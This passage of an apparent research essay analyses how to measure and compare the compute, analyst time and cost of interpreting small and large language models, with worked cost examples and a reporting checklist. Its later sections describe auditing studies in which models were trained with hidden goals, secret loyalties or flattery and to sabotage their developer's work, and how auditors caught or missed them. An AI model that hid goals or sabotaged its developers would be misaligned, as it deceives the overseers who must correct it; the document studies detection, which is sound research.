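| 0.75 | 392 | 392 |
| 0.78 | 8,300 | 1,290 |
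| 0.80 | Out of reach | 3,960 |

The large model takes almost five times as much effort as the small model to reach 0.60 but less than a sixth as much to reach 0.78, so the choice of target determines which model takes less effort. A sensible target depends on the intended use, such as how accurate a label has to be before someone relies on it to detect deception. Estimates of the effort needed near a ceiling are also very uncertain. If the small model's ceiling were 0.79 instead of 0.80, reaching 0.78 would take ten times as much effort.

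Gao and colleagues used this kind of correction when they counted the latents larger models needed to reach the same error. Card and colleagues used it to estimate budgets that other researchers had not reported. They tuned BiDAF, a model that answers questions about a passage, until its expected score matched the score its developers published. That took 55 trials, or about 18 days on a graphics card. For four models on another task, the number of trials ranged from 2 to 20. These estimates depend on the range of settings Card and colleagues searched, which may have been better or worse than the original developers' range.

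### Ceilings

A model's ceiling comes closest to what we usually mean when we call a model interpretable, but nobody can measure it directly, so researchers extrapolate. With scores $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$ at budgets of 1, 10 and 100 units, a curve of the form used here has its ceiling at

$$c = \frac{s_1 s_3 - s_2^2}{s_1 + s_3 - 2s_2}$$

When the scores contain no error, this recovers exactly 0.80 and 0.85. If the score at 100 units is 0.01 too high for the small model and 0.01 too low for the large one, the estimated ceilings become 0.846 and 0.812, which reverses the models' ranking. Errors of 0.01 can easily occur when each budget has only one training run. Such a curve also fits three points perfectly whatever the true shape, so a researcher needs at least a fourth point to check the fit.

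Real estimates of the ceiling often extrapolate well beyond the data. The ceiling fitted to Llama-3.1 8B was 0.04 above the best dictionary of that type trained in the study. Even a correct ceiling may not matter in practice, since the large model in our example needs about 850,000 units of effort to come within 0.01 of it.

### Subtracting an untrained network

Because untrained networks can also score well, a researcher can give an untrained copy of each model the same effort and report

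$$S(E) - S_{\text{untrained}}(E)$$

Subtracting the score of an untrained copy measures how much of a model's score depends on what it learned. In our example, the small trained model scores 0.781 at 10,000 units and the large one scores 0.812. Suppose their untrained copies score 0.45 and 0.50. Subtracting leaves 0.331 for the small model and 0.312 for the large one, so the small model now ranks higher.

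But the large model also had less room to score above its control. If we divide each model's lead by the largest lead possible, the large model is ahead again, with 0.312/0.50, or 0.62, compared with 0.331/0.55, or 0.60, for the small model. Neither formula is obviously right, so researchers should publish the raw scores so that readers can calculate both.

Subtraction can also remove real understanding. A latent for the word "trainers" correctly explains part of a trained network, even if an untrained network has one too. The correction is useful for finding out what training added, but it underestimates how much of the network people can explain. It also doubles the analyst effort and compute the study needs.

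### Publishing the whole curve

Readers who see both effort curves can read off the result for their own budget or target. Producing the full curves often takes little extra effort or compute. If each budget is ten times the one before, all the smaller runs together add about 11% to what the largest run uses.

When effort means the number of attempts, the curve costs nothing extra. Suppose an analyst has written $N$ explanations of a latent and sorted their scores from lowest ($v_1$) to highest ($v_N$). Card and colleagues estimate the expected best score from $n$ attempts as

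$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i\left[\left(\frac{i}{N}\right)^{n} - \left(\frac{i-1}{N}\right)^{n}\right]$$

The term in brackets is the probability that the $i$th score is the highest of $n$ random draws. With invented scores of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, the formula gives 0.60 for one attempt and 0.644 for two.

That second value is slightly too low. The three possible pairs of different attempts have best scores of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.7, which average 0.667, but the formula also includes pairs that use the same attempt twice. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) proved that the estimator is biased, found that it tends to underestimate, and derived an unbiased one. In a comparison of model sizes, the bias would matter most if one team had many more attempts to draw from than the other.

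Interpretability studies need two precautions. First, the analyst should rank the explanations on one set of passages and put their scores on new passages into the formula, so that luck doesn't distort the curve. Second, the analyst should make no claims beyond the budget used. Card and colleagues follow this rule because no sample can beat the best attempt already made, so the curve always flattens as $n$ approaches $N$. A ceiling fitted to such a curve will mostly match the best score in the sample.

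The best method can change more than once as the compute budget grows. Card and colleagues compared three ways of representing words for a sentiment classifier. One was best with less than two hours of compute, another between about six hours and a day, and the third with ten days. An earlier paper had recommended the second over the third, but that recommendation was right only for budgets around the middle range.

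Research on AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, has adopted a version of this practice. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) re-ran three elaborate agents on 164 programming problems. They also tested a very simple strategy that called GPT-4 up to five times and made its output slightly more random each time. The simple strategy's accuracy was not significantly different from that of the best elaborate agent, and one of the elaborate agents cost over 50 times as much. The researchers argue that evaluations must control for cost even if nobody minds the expense, because retrying can raise accuracy without any scientific advance.

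Kapoor and colleagues plot accuracy against cost and draw the *Pareto frontier*, the line through the agents that no other agent beats on both. They join neighbouring agents with straight lines because a user can send some tasks to one agent and the rest to the other. An analyst can likewise label some latents with a method that takes little effort or compute and others with one that takes more. A frontier over all available methods would be fairer to both models than an effort curve for a single method, which may suit one model better.

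Agent researchers still report costs this way. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Wealth-Management Workflows* (2025) follows Kapoor and colleagues and records each task's cost alongside its success. *TraceBench* (2026), a test of how well agents find the causes of events in recorded data, plots accuracy against cost over five repeated runs, with error bars on both. Estimates of interpretation effort need error bars too. For example, the filter on Boltz-1 cut the evaluations per useful latent by a factor of 4.4, but the 95% interval runs from 2.2 to 8.5.

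### Combining chips and people

The curves above treat effort as one number, but a real study uses both chip-hours and analyst hours. The simplest way to combine them is to convert both to money. If a study uses $G$ chip-hours at price $p$ and $H$ analyst hours at wage $w$, it costs

$$pG + wH$$

In a hypothetical case, one team spends 100 chip-hours and 40 analyst hours on a small model, and another spends 1,000 chip-hours and 10 analyst hours on a large one. Both teams reach the same score. A chip-hour costs $5.

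| Analyst's wage per hour | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| $60 | $2,900 | $5,600 |
| $150 | $6,500 | $6,500 |
| $250 | $10,500 | $7,500 |

The large model costs more if the analysts are students and less if they are senior engineers. Nothing about either model has changed.

Prices for language models vary even more. *TraceBench* lists Claude Opus 4.6 at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, and MiniMax M2.7 at $0.30 and $1.20. Labelling and scoring a latent with 25,000 input and 5,000 output tokens would cost about $0.25 with Claude and $0.0135 with MiniMax (our calculation with an invented workload). Claude's listed input price falls to $0.50 per million tokens for input the provider has stored from an earlier request, so the order of a team's requests also affects the bill.

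Kapoor and colleagues recommend using dollars when a company is choosing which system to buy, and compute when a scientist needs measurements that don't change when a supplier cuts its prices. By the same reasoning, a government deciding whether it can afford to audit a model should look at dollars, while someone asking whether large models are inherently harder to understand should look at FLOPs and hours. Kapoor and colleagues also suggest publishing token counts alongside dollar costs, so that readers can recalculate the cost at current prices.

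Reporting compute and analyst time separately avoids having to choose a wage. If one model needs less of both, it is cheaper to interpret at any prices. If it needs more of one and less of the other, as in the invented case, readers can decide for themselves how much compute an hour of analyst time is worth. We think separate reporting should be the default, because money can't always buy more of the scarce resource. For example, a team that can rent a thousand chips tomorrow still can't hire a hundred experienced circuit analysts.

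A third option is to give all analysts the same tools and the same amount of compute, then measure how many hours each takes to reach a correct answer on a fixed task, such as predicting the effect of removing a particular latent. Researchers should assign analysts to models at random and count those who run out of time, since dropping them would make the harder model look easier.

Such experiments need many people because analysts work at different speeds. Suppose the natural logarithm of the time taken has a standard deviation of 0.7, so that one person often takes twice as long as another. Detecting that one model takes 1.5 times as long as another would then require about 47 analysts per model (our calculation, for an 80% chance of detection). Having each analyst work on both models would reduce the number, but analysts would carry over what they learned from the first model to the second.

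Even a little unrecorded human help can distort a comparison. Kapoor and colleagues cite an experiment in which simple feedback from people raised GPT-4's success rate on challenging programming problems from 0% to over 86%.

### Dividing up shared costs

A team trains a dictionary once and may then use it for thousands of questions. If training costs $F$, each question costs another $v$, and people ask $q$ questions, the average cost per question is

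$$\frac{F}{q} + v$$

Suppose that $F$ is 1,000 units and $v$ is 5 for both a small and a large model. If researchers ask 10 questions about the small model and 1,000 about the large one, the averages per question are 105 and 6 units. The large model appears to take far less effort to study only because more people are interested in it. Reporting $F$, $v$ and $q$ separately prevents this mistake.

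Kapoor and colleagues measured this kind of trade-off in a question-answering system. They spent extra compute once to find shorter prompts, which cut the cost of each later question by 53% with one model and 41% with another. The savings covered the extra spending after 1,350 questions.

They also show that a test can spread costs over an unrealistic number of questions. In NovelQA, a test about long novels, a model reads a novel once and answers all the questions about it together. In that setup, a system that looks up relevant passages costs half as much as one that reads the whole book. When people ask one question at a time, as they usually do, the lookup system costs less than a twentieth as much. Similarly, spreading a dictionary's cost over every question anyone might ask would understate the cost for an auditor who has only one question.

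Collecting activations raises the same problem, since in a deep model it can take about five times as much compute as training one dictionary. Koriagin and colleagues note that dictionaries of different sizes and types can share a single set of stored activations. A team that trains 20 dictionaries this way could report about a fifth as much compute per dictionary as a team that trains one (our calculation). Both figures would be accurate, so each team has to state how it divided the compute used to collect activations.

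Jedryszek and Crook tried to work out whether their filter saved enough money to justify training two extra dictionaries. Judging all 141 latents cost $28.76, compared with $2.94 for the 17 that passed the filter, so the filter would save money only if the extra training cost less than $26. For the full dictionary of 2,048 latents, they estimate that judging would cost $420 without the filter and $43 with it, which raises that limit to $377. Neither limit accounts for the useful latents that the filter discards. They had not recorded the compute used to train their dictionaries, so they could only estimate the break-even point.

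Jedryszek and Crook's study also shows why measured costs are better than estimates. They first estimated the number of output tokens from a run on easily interpreted latents. The full set took 2.2 times as many tokens as estimated, because the judge wrote more about ambiguous latents. A team that extrapolates its labelling costs from a small model to a large one could make the same mistake.

### Counting the failures

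Papers usually report only the effort spent on the analysis that worked. If each attempt takes effort $c$ and succeeds with probability $p$, the expected effort per success is $c/p$. For example, an attempt might take 10 hours on either a small or a large model, but succeed half the time on the small one and a fifth of the time on the large one. Papers that describe only the successes will report 10 hours for both models, although a success takes an average of 20 hours on the small model and 50 on the large one.

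*AI Agent Systems* (2026), a survey, recommends reporting the estimated dollar cost per successful completion, along with the number of retries. Its formula averages the cost over all runs, so readers still have to divide by the success rate. An interpretability team must also decide what counts as a success before it starts. Otherwise it can lower the cost by accepting weaker explanations.

Failed study designs are also part of the effort of interpretation. Jedryszek and Crook disclose that their first comparison of stable and unstable latents found no difference. They then looked at a broader sample and later settled on latents that activate less often, partly because an earlier analysis had shown a stronger effect there. They warn readers to interpret the results with that choice in mind. Few readers would have guessed this history from the final experiment, and an estimate of effort that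 covers only that experiment leaves out the work of finding where the method helps.

Some past effort can't be counted. Card and colleagues say there may be no simple way to make a comparison fair, because years of experience with a popular model help researchers choose good settings for it. Similarly, no current budget includes past tuning of interpretability methods on small models.

### What papers disclose

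Outsiders can apply these corrections only if researchers publish enough information. The four studies below each leave out something different, though they are not a random sample.

| Study | Subject model | Effort disclosed | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet | Number of latents, share of dead latents | Model size, units on some plots |
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-4 | Latents, tokens, compute as a fraction of GPT-4's | Model width and pretraining tokens |
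| Koriagin and colleagues | Llama-3.1 8B, Qwen3 | Latents, new and repeated tokens | Full account of chips, running time and total compute |
| Jedryszek and Crook | Boltz-1 | Requests, tokens and dollars for judging latents | Compute for training the dictionaries |

Templeton and colleagues say they withheld Claude 3 Sonnet's size and left units off certain plots because the model is proprietary for safety and competitive reasons. Without the size, nobody outside Anthropic can place the results on a curve of interpretability against model size, even if they account for effort.

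OpenAI's choice is more useful. A fraction of GPT-4's pretraining compute is exactly what a comparison at equal shares requires, and it doesn't reveal how large the model is. It is no help with equal absolute budgets. For the largest dictionary, we can calculate about $8 \times 10^{18}$ FLOPs for each dimension of GPT-4's width, but the width is secret. (The 10% figure mentioned earlier for this dictionary describes its quality, though readers could easily mistake it for the cost.)

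Koriagin and colleagues answered "No" to a standard conference checklist's questions about compute resources and error bars. They did publish the number of latents and tokens for open models, so we could estimate the training compute with the formula for sparse autoencoders. That estimate would leave out the compute they used for tuning and discarded runs.

Jedryszek and Crook report the most precise cost of the four, but their $28.76 covers only one stage. It excludes the requests that generated descriptions and the researchers' work matching those descriptions to biological categories by hand.

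Poor disclosure is an old problem in machine learning. Card and colleagues checked 50 randomly chosen papers from a 2018 language processing conference, and none reported everything on their checklist. While 74% gave at least some of the best settings, only 14% gave running times and 10% gave the number of trials, so readers usually could not tell how many settings had been tried.

### What a claim about model size should report

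- The parameters, width, depth and pretraining tokens of each subject model. If the developer keeps these secret, interpretation compute as a share of pretraining compute.
- For each dictionary, the number of live latents, active latents per token, new and repeated training tokens, and FLOPs.
- The language model that wrote and scored the labels, the tokens it used, the price on that date, and the number of attempts per label.
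- Analyst hours at each stage and the analysts' experience, including time spent on prompts and designs that failed.
- Shared costs, listed separately from the cost of each new question.
- Scores for both models at four or more budgets, with the variation between repeated runs and the budget at which the curves cross, if they do.
- Raw scores for an untrained network of each size, given the same effort.
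- The definition of equal effort behind the claim, and whether the researchers chose it before they saw the results.

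## Do cheaper methods and AI analysts remove the problem?

Interpretation requires less and less compute and analyst effort. Researchers have reduced the compute needed to train dictionaries, language-model agents now do part of an analyst's work, and some developers build models that are easier to interpret from the start. These advances make large models more practical to study, but each one reduces only some of the compute and effort required, and leaves the rest unchanged or moves it to a stage where it is easy to overlook.

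### Cheaper dictionaries

An ordinary dictionary has to run its encoder on every latent to find the few that are active. Software that skips inactive latents can't avoid this step, which then takes up most of the training time. Mudide, Engels and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders*, split the dictionary into several smaller ones, called *experts*. For each activation vector $x$, a small router gives every expert a probability,

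$$p(x) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W_{\text{router}}\,(x - b_{\text{router}})\right)$$

and only the most probable expert, $i^*$, processes the vector. The reconstruction is

$$\hat{x} = p_{i^*}(x)\, E_{i^*}(x - b) + b$$

where $E_{i^*}$ is that expert's output and $b$ is a learned offset. Multiplying by the probability lets training improve the router as well as the experts. A second term in the loss stops the router from sending most of the vectors to a few experts.

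On one layer of GPT-2 small, these switch dictionaries often matched the error of ordinary ones with about a tenth of the training compute, but they needed more latents. Some concepts occur in text that goes to several experts, and each of those experts needs its own latent for the concept. When Mudide and colleagues gave both kinds of dictionary the same number of latents, 5% to 10% of the switch dictionaries' directions had a near-duplicate (a cosine similarity above 0.9), while ordinary dictionaries had none. Switch dictionaries also did worse on the outputs of MLP and attention blocks.

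The tenfold saving applies only to training the dictionary. For a full set with an expansion factor of 16, running the subject model to collect activations takes an eighth as much compute as training. If training compute falls to a tenth, total compute falls fivefold, from 1.125 to 0.225 times the original training compute, and collecting activations then takes more compute than training (our calculation).

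Labelling can become more expensive even when compute per token stays roughly the same. A switch dictionary with eight experts of 24,576 latents each takes roughly the same compute per token as one ordinary dictionary of 24,576 latents and reconstructs activations better, but it has 196,608 latents to label. At the price per label given earlier, labelling them would cost about $4,600 instead of $580.

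Memory is a separate limit. In *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?*, chanind-goodfire, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, fitted a dictionary of about a million latents on a single graphics card by storing most numbers less precisely. The tests covered one layer in each of two models, which had 2 and 3 billion parameters.

### Reusing stored activations

Training a dictionary repeatedly on the same activations also saves money. Koriagin and colleagues recommend storing only enough activations to reach the plateau in explained variance, then replaying them for the rest of training. They say this cuts storage by a factor of 8 to 64. Replay also reduces the compute for running the subject model, which has to produce each stored activation only once. The dictionary still trains for as many steps, so its training compute doesn't change. The cost of labels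 doesn't change either.

The saving shrinks as dictionaries grow. With 1.28 billion training tokens, it was a factor of 32 to 64 for dictionaries of 16,000 latents but only 4 to 8 for 128,000. The saving also depends on how much quality the team will give up. On Python code, storage fell by a factor of 16 when the researchers accepted a loss of 0.005 in explained variance, and by a factor of 8 when they accepted half that loss.

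At the largest training budget, every dictionary size reached its plateau at roughly 1,250 unique activations per latent (our calculation). GPT-4's dictionary of 16 million latents was trained on 40 billion tokens, or 2,500 per latent. If the same ratio held for this dictionary, which is 125 times larger than any in the replay study, replay would only have halved the storage. So replay saves least for the large dictionaries that large models seem to need.

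Rare concepts set another limit. If a concept occurs with probability $p$ per token and the occurrences are independent, a store of $U$ activations misses it with probability

$$(1-p)^U$$

A concept that occurs once in 100 million tokens has an 82% chance of being absent from a store of 20 million tokens. A dictionary with 16,000 latents would probably never learn such a concept anyway, but a team that reuses a small store to train a much larger dictionary could miss it without seeing much change in explained variance.

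### Agents that test their own labels

A language model usually writes a label for a latent from a handful of passages and never revises it. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, built an agent that tests and revises labels. Given a first label, it writes 12 prompts that should activate the latent and 12 similar ones that shouldn't, runs them through the subject model and scores the label on seven measures. It then rewrites the label based on where it did worst and tests it again, for up to four rounds.

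| | One-shot label | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model calls | 1 | 13 |
| Tokens | 727 | 16,867 |
| Seconds | 7.4 | 176 |
| Cost | $0.0002 | $0.0061 |

These are averages over 26 latents, and both methods used GPT-4o mini as the language model. The agent costs 34 times as much (the researchers calculated this from unrounded costs) but still less than a cent per latent. Running it on the 12 million live latents in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary would cost about $73,000 and take 67 years if it processed them one at a time.

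Using a stronger language model costs more. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando project a cost of $0.12 per latent with GPT-5.4. That figure is probably too low, because their projection for GPT-4o mini, about $0.002, is less than a third of the cost they measured. If the GPT-5.4 projection is low by the same ratio, the actual cost would be about $0.41 per latent.

The reported results do not show that the extra effort produces better labels. The researchers report that a refined label beat the one-shot label for 79% of latents with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet and 64% with GPT-4o mini. However, each one-shot label competed against four refined labels, so a refined label would come first 80% of the time if all five were equally good. The results for Gemini and Claude are about what chance would produce (the Claude test covered only 60 latents), and with GPT-4o mini the one-shot label won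 almost twice as often as the 20% expected by chance.

Refinement helped in some cases. One latent's first label mentioned technology and troubleshooting but missed that the text was in informal French, and all four refined labels corrected this. To find out how often refinement helps, researchers would need to compare only the last label with the first, on passages not used in the refinement.

### Looking for a planted secret

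Audits can measure an analyst's effort against a known answer. One team trains a model to have a hidden goal and keep it secret, and other people try to discover the goal. Anthropic first gave this task to teams of human researchers. Each person can attempt it only once, because afterwards they know the answer, and auditors differ in skill, so it is nearly impossible to repeat the audit with enough experts for reliable statistics.

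AI agents can be restarted from scratch any number of times. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* described an agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. The agent found the hidden goal in 13% of attempts. Its main weakness was fixing on an early guess. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

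If the runs were independent and the pooling step always recognised a correct answer, four runs would reach 42% and ten would reach 75% (our calculation). Anthropic describes "many" runs, so the agents probably shared some mistakes or the pooling step overlooked some correct answers. Reporting 42% without the number of runs leaves out most of the effort. The researchers also developed the agent on the same game they tested it on, which may have raised both rates.

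Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much broader test in *AuditBench*. They planted 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, in 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter model. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could write 25,000 tokens per attempt and then make ten guesses, and an attempt succeeded if any guess was right. It made 16 attempts on each model with each of 13 sets of tools. That is 11,648 attempts in total, which would take people more than 11,000 hours even at an hour each (our calculation).

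With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The most helpful added tool raised the rate to 58.0% by having a second language model write many varied openings for the subject model to continue. When the agent had to write the openings itself, it did no better than with chat alone. Sparse autoencoders helped little on any type of model.

These attempts used equal effort only in that each had the same limit of 25,000 tokens on what the investigator writes. The limit excludes what its tools produce, so the second language model's work did not count toward it. Part of the gain from 35.5% to 58.0% may therefore reflect more compute.

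Success also depended heavily on how a model had learned its behaviour. The best tool succeeded more than 80% of the time on models trained on documents describing the behaviour, but helped much less on models trained on example conversations. On the document-trained models with the weaker training against confessing, tools that read the model's internals raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. Sheshadri and colleagues based the document method on the one in Anthropic's hidden-goal game. That may be why interpretability tools looked more valuable in that game, which Anthropic says they were key to winning.

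People still contribute something the agents lack. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 conversations, with scores and summaries. Using this material, a researcher correctly identified all five models within the two-hour limit, which is about 24 minutes per model.

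The automated auditor's report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The auditor had usually flagged the incriminating conversations for the other two, but averaging hid them among many odd but less serious ones. The researcher found them by reading the highest-scoring conversations. The automated auditor therefore greatly reduced the analyst hours needed but did not eliminate them, at least for this one experienced human auditor and for saboteurs that did not try to hide.

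### Paying during training

Another approach is to put in the effort before anyone asks a question, by training a model to be interpretable. Madsen and colleagues argue that this has little downside. They compared models with and without their layer of labelled concepts, and found that the layer changed the exponents for compute-optimal training by a small, fixed amount. Their 8-billion-parameter model scored within about 10% of comparable open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute.

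The rival models had more training, so we can't use that 10% gap to measure the overhead from the concepts. A fixed increase in an exponent can also produce an overhead that grows with scale. As a hypothetical example, if the compute needed for a given quality grew with an exponent 0.01 higher, the overhead would be 7% after a thousandfold increase in scale and 15% after a millionfold increase.

Labelling over a trillion tokens also takes compute. If the annotator had a billion parameters (an invented figure), the labelling would take about 2 × 10²¹ FLOPs, or 3.5% of the main pretraining run. Other models trained on the same text could reuse the labels. A comparison that counts only the hours people spend analysing the finished model would leave out this compute.

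OpenAI's weight-sparse models have a far larger overhead. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code, zeroing all but the largest weights after each training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remains. Because each neuron has so few connections, the circuits for simple tasks are roughly one-sixteenth the size of those in an ordinary model that predicts text equally well. One circuit, which selects a single or double quotation mark to close a string, has 12 nodes and nine connections.

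The researchers spent about a day of work on each of the three circuits they studied by hand. They chose these tasks because the circuits looked simple. A sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as an ordinary model of similar ability.

We can estimate when that trade pays off. Suppose that reading time is proportional to circuit size, so a circuit takes one day in the sparse model and 16 in the ordinary one, and that an analyst costs $1,200 a day. Each circuit then saves $18,000. If the ordinary model cost $1,000 to train, the sparse one pays for itself after six to 56 circuits. If it cost $1 million, the team would have to study between 5,500 and 55,500 circuits, before counting the extra compute for running the model. (All these prices are invented.)

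Agents may shorten that day of work. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's system searched one of these sparse models and found two of the four neurons that people had identified for closing strings. The system took under two minutes, which they compare with the researcher's day. But the people had also traced the connections between neurons, removed unnecessary parts and tested their descriptions by intervening on the model, so the search replaced only one step of their work.

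The sparse models also complicate comparisons across model sizes. When Gao, Rajaram and colleagues increased the total number of parameters and kept the number of nonzero weights fixed, the models became both more capable and easier to interpret. But the larger models took more compute to train, and in this method training compute is part of the interpretation effort. The researchers have not been able to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

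### Larger models get newer tools

Large models tend to be recent, and analysts study recent models with recent tools. If methods improve every year, published results can show interpretability rising with size even when size makes models harder to understand.

Suppose that a model with $N$ parameters, studied in year $t$, gets the score

$$S = \alpha + \beta \log_{10} N + \gamma t$$

$\beta$ is the effect of a tenfold increase in size, and $\gamma$ is the effect of one year's progress in methods. If analysts study models $\delta$ years later, on average, for each tenfold increase in size, someone who ignores the dates will measure $\beta + \gamma\delta$ instead of $\beta$. With the invented values $\beta = -0.03$, $\gamma = 0.05$ and $\delta = 1$, the apparent effect of size is +0.02.

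Labelling costs can fall so fast that two teams spending the same amount a year apart do very different amounts of work. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, estimated that labelling 1.5 million latents from GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with the open model Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024. Earlier methods would have cost about $200,000. At that rate, $1,300 would have paid for fewer than 10,000 labels (our calculation).

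Using the same new method on both models removes this bias but can still change which model comes out ahead. The two invented effort curves in the previous section cross at 392 units of effort. If a new method makes each unit ten times as productive, they cross at about 39. With the old method, a team that spends 100 units on each model finds the small one ahead, by 0.725 to 0.699. With the new method, the same effort puts the large one ahead, by 0.774 to 0.762.

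Researchers can separate the effects of better methods and model size by re-analysing old models with current tools. The change in an old model's score measures progress in method, and the remaining difference between models of different sizes is easier to attribute to size. Studies that analyse a whole family of models at once, such as Koriagin and colleagues' comparison of three Qwen3 models, avoid the problem.

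### Can effort keep pace?

Some researchers see scaling up as mostly an engineering problem. In an online discussion of Gao and colleagues' 2024 paper on dictionaries, one of its authors wrote that once researchers have a recipe they trust, the engineering to scale it up is "doable" and might add another year. The commenter had very low confidence in all the numbers, and expected it to be harder to recognise the important structures in an enormous network where each part does something tiny and dull. Anthropic has described its own work in similar terms in a post to attract engineers, with examples such as how to shuffle activations when there are too many to fit in memory.

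However, methods have to keep becoming more efficient as models grow. If each generation of models needs three times as many latents (a growth rate we invented for illustration), the rule that compute grows as $n^{1.6}$ means 5.8 times the compute per generation. By our calculation, a tenfold saving like that of the switch dictionaries would then offset about 1.3 generations of growth.

By late 2025, OpenAI's researchers had become more doubtful about explaining everything. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, whose first author also led the 2024 paper, call it prohibitively expensive to understand a frontier model across all of its training text. They suggest covering a narrow but important range of tasks, such as those involving deception or refusal. They also accept that capable models may do complex things that no simple description can capture. If so, there would be a low limit on how well analysts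 could explain large models, and cheaper methods would only help them reach it sooner. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott's May 2025 essay, *The misguided quest for mechanistic AI interpretability*, went further. Technical papers such as *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) cite it.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that the field has to hurry. *Anthropic CEO: We Must Understand AI Models Before 2027*, on the news site AiNews.com, reports that he wants tools by 2027 that reliably detect most problems in a model. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* cites the same essay for an estimate that reliably understanding models' internals will take 5 to 10 years. Detecting problems is easier, since an auditor can find a hidden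 goal without explaining the rest of the model. But in the 2026 audits, the automated auditor working alone missed two of three undisguised saboteurs, and the investigator's biggest gains came from better prompting rather than from reading activations.

The forum post *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* responds to such limits by recommending interpretability as one part of a "pragmatic portfolio", alongside methods such as honeypots, which are situations designed to tempt a model into revealing its intentions. We find this persuasive for safety work, and a narrower aim would also make model sizes easier to compare. Analysts can look for the same hidden behaviour in a small and a large model and record the effort it takes, even if labelling every latent in either is impractical. Sheshadri and colleagues have already planted their 14 behaviours in a model with 14 billion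 parameters as well as the one with 70 billion. The two models come from different families, so a difference in success between them could not be attributed to size alone.
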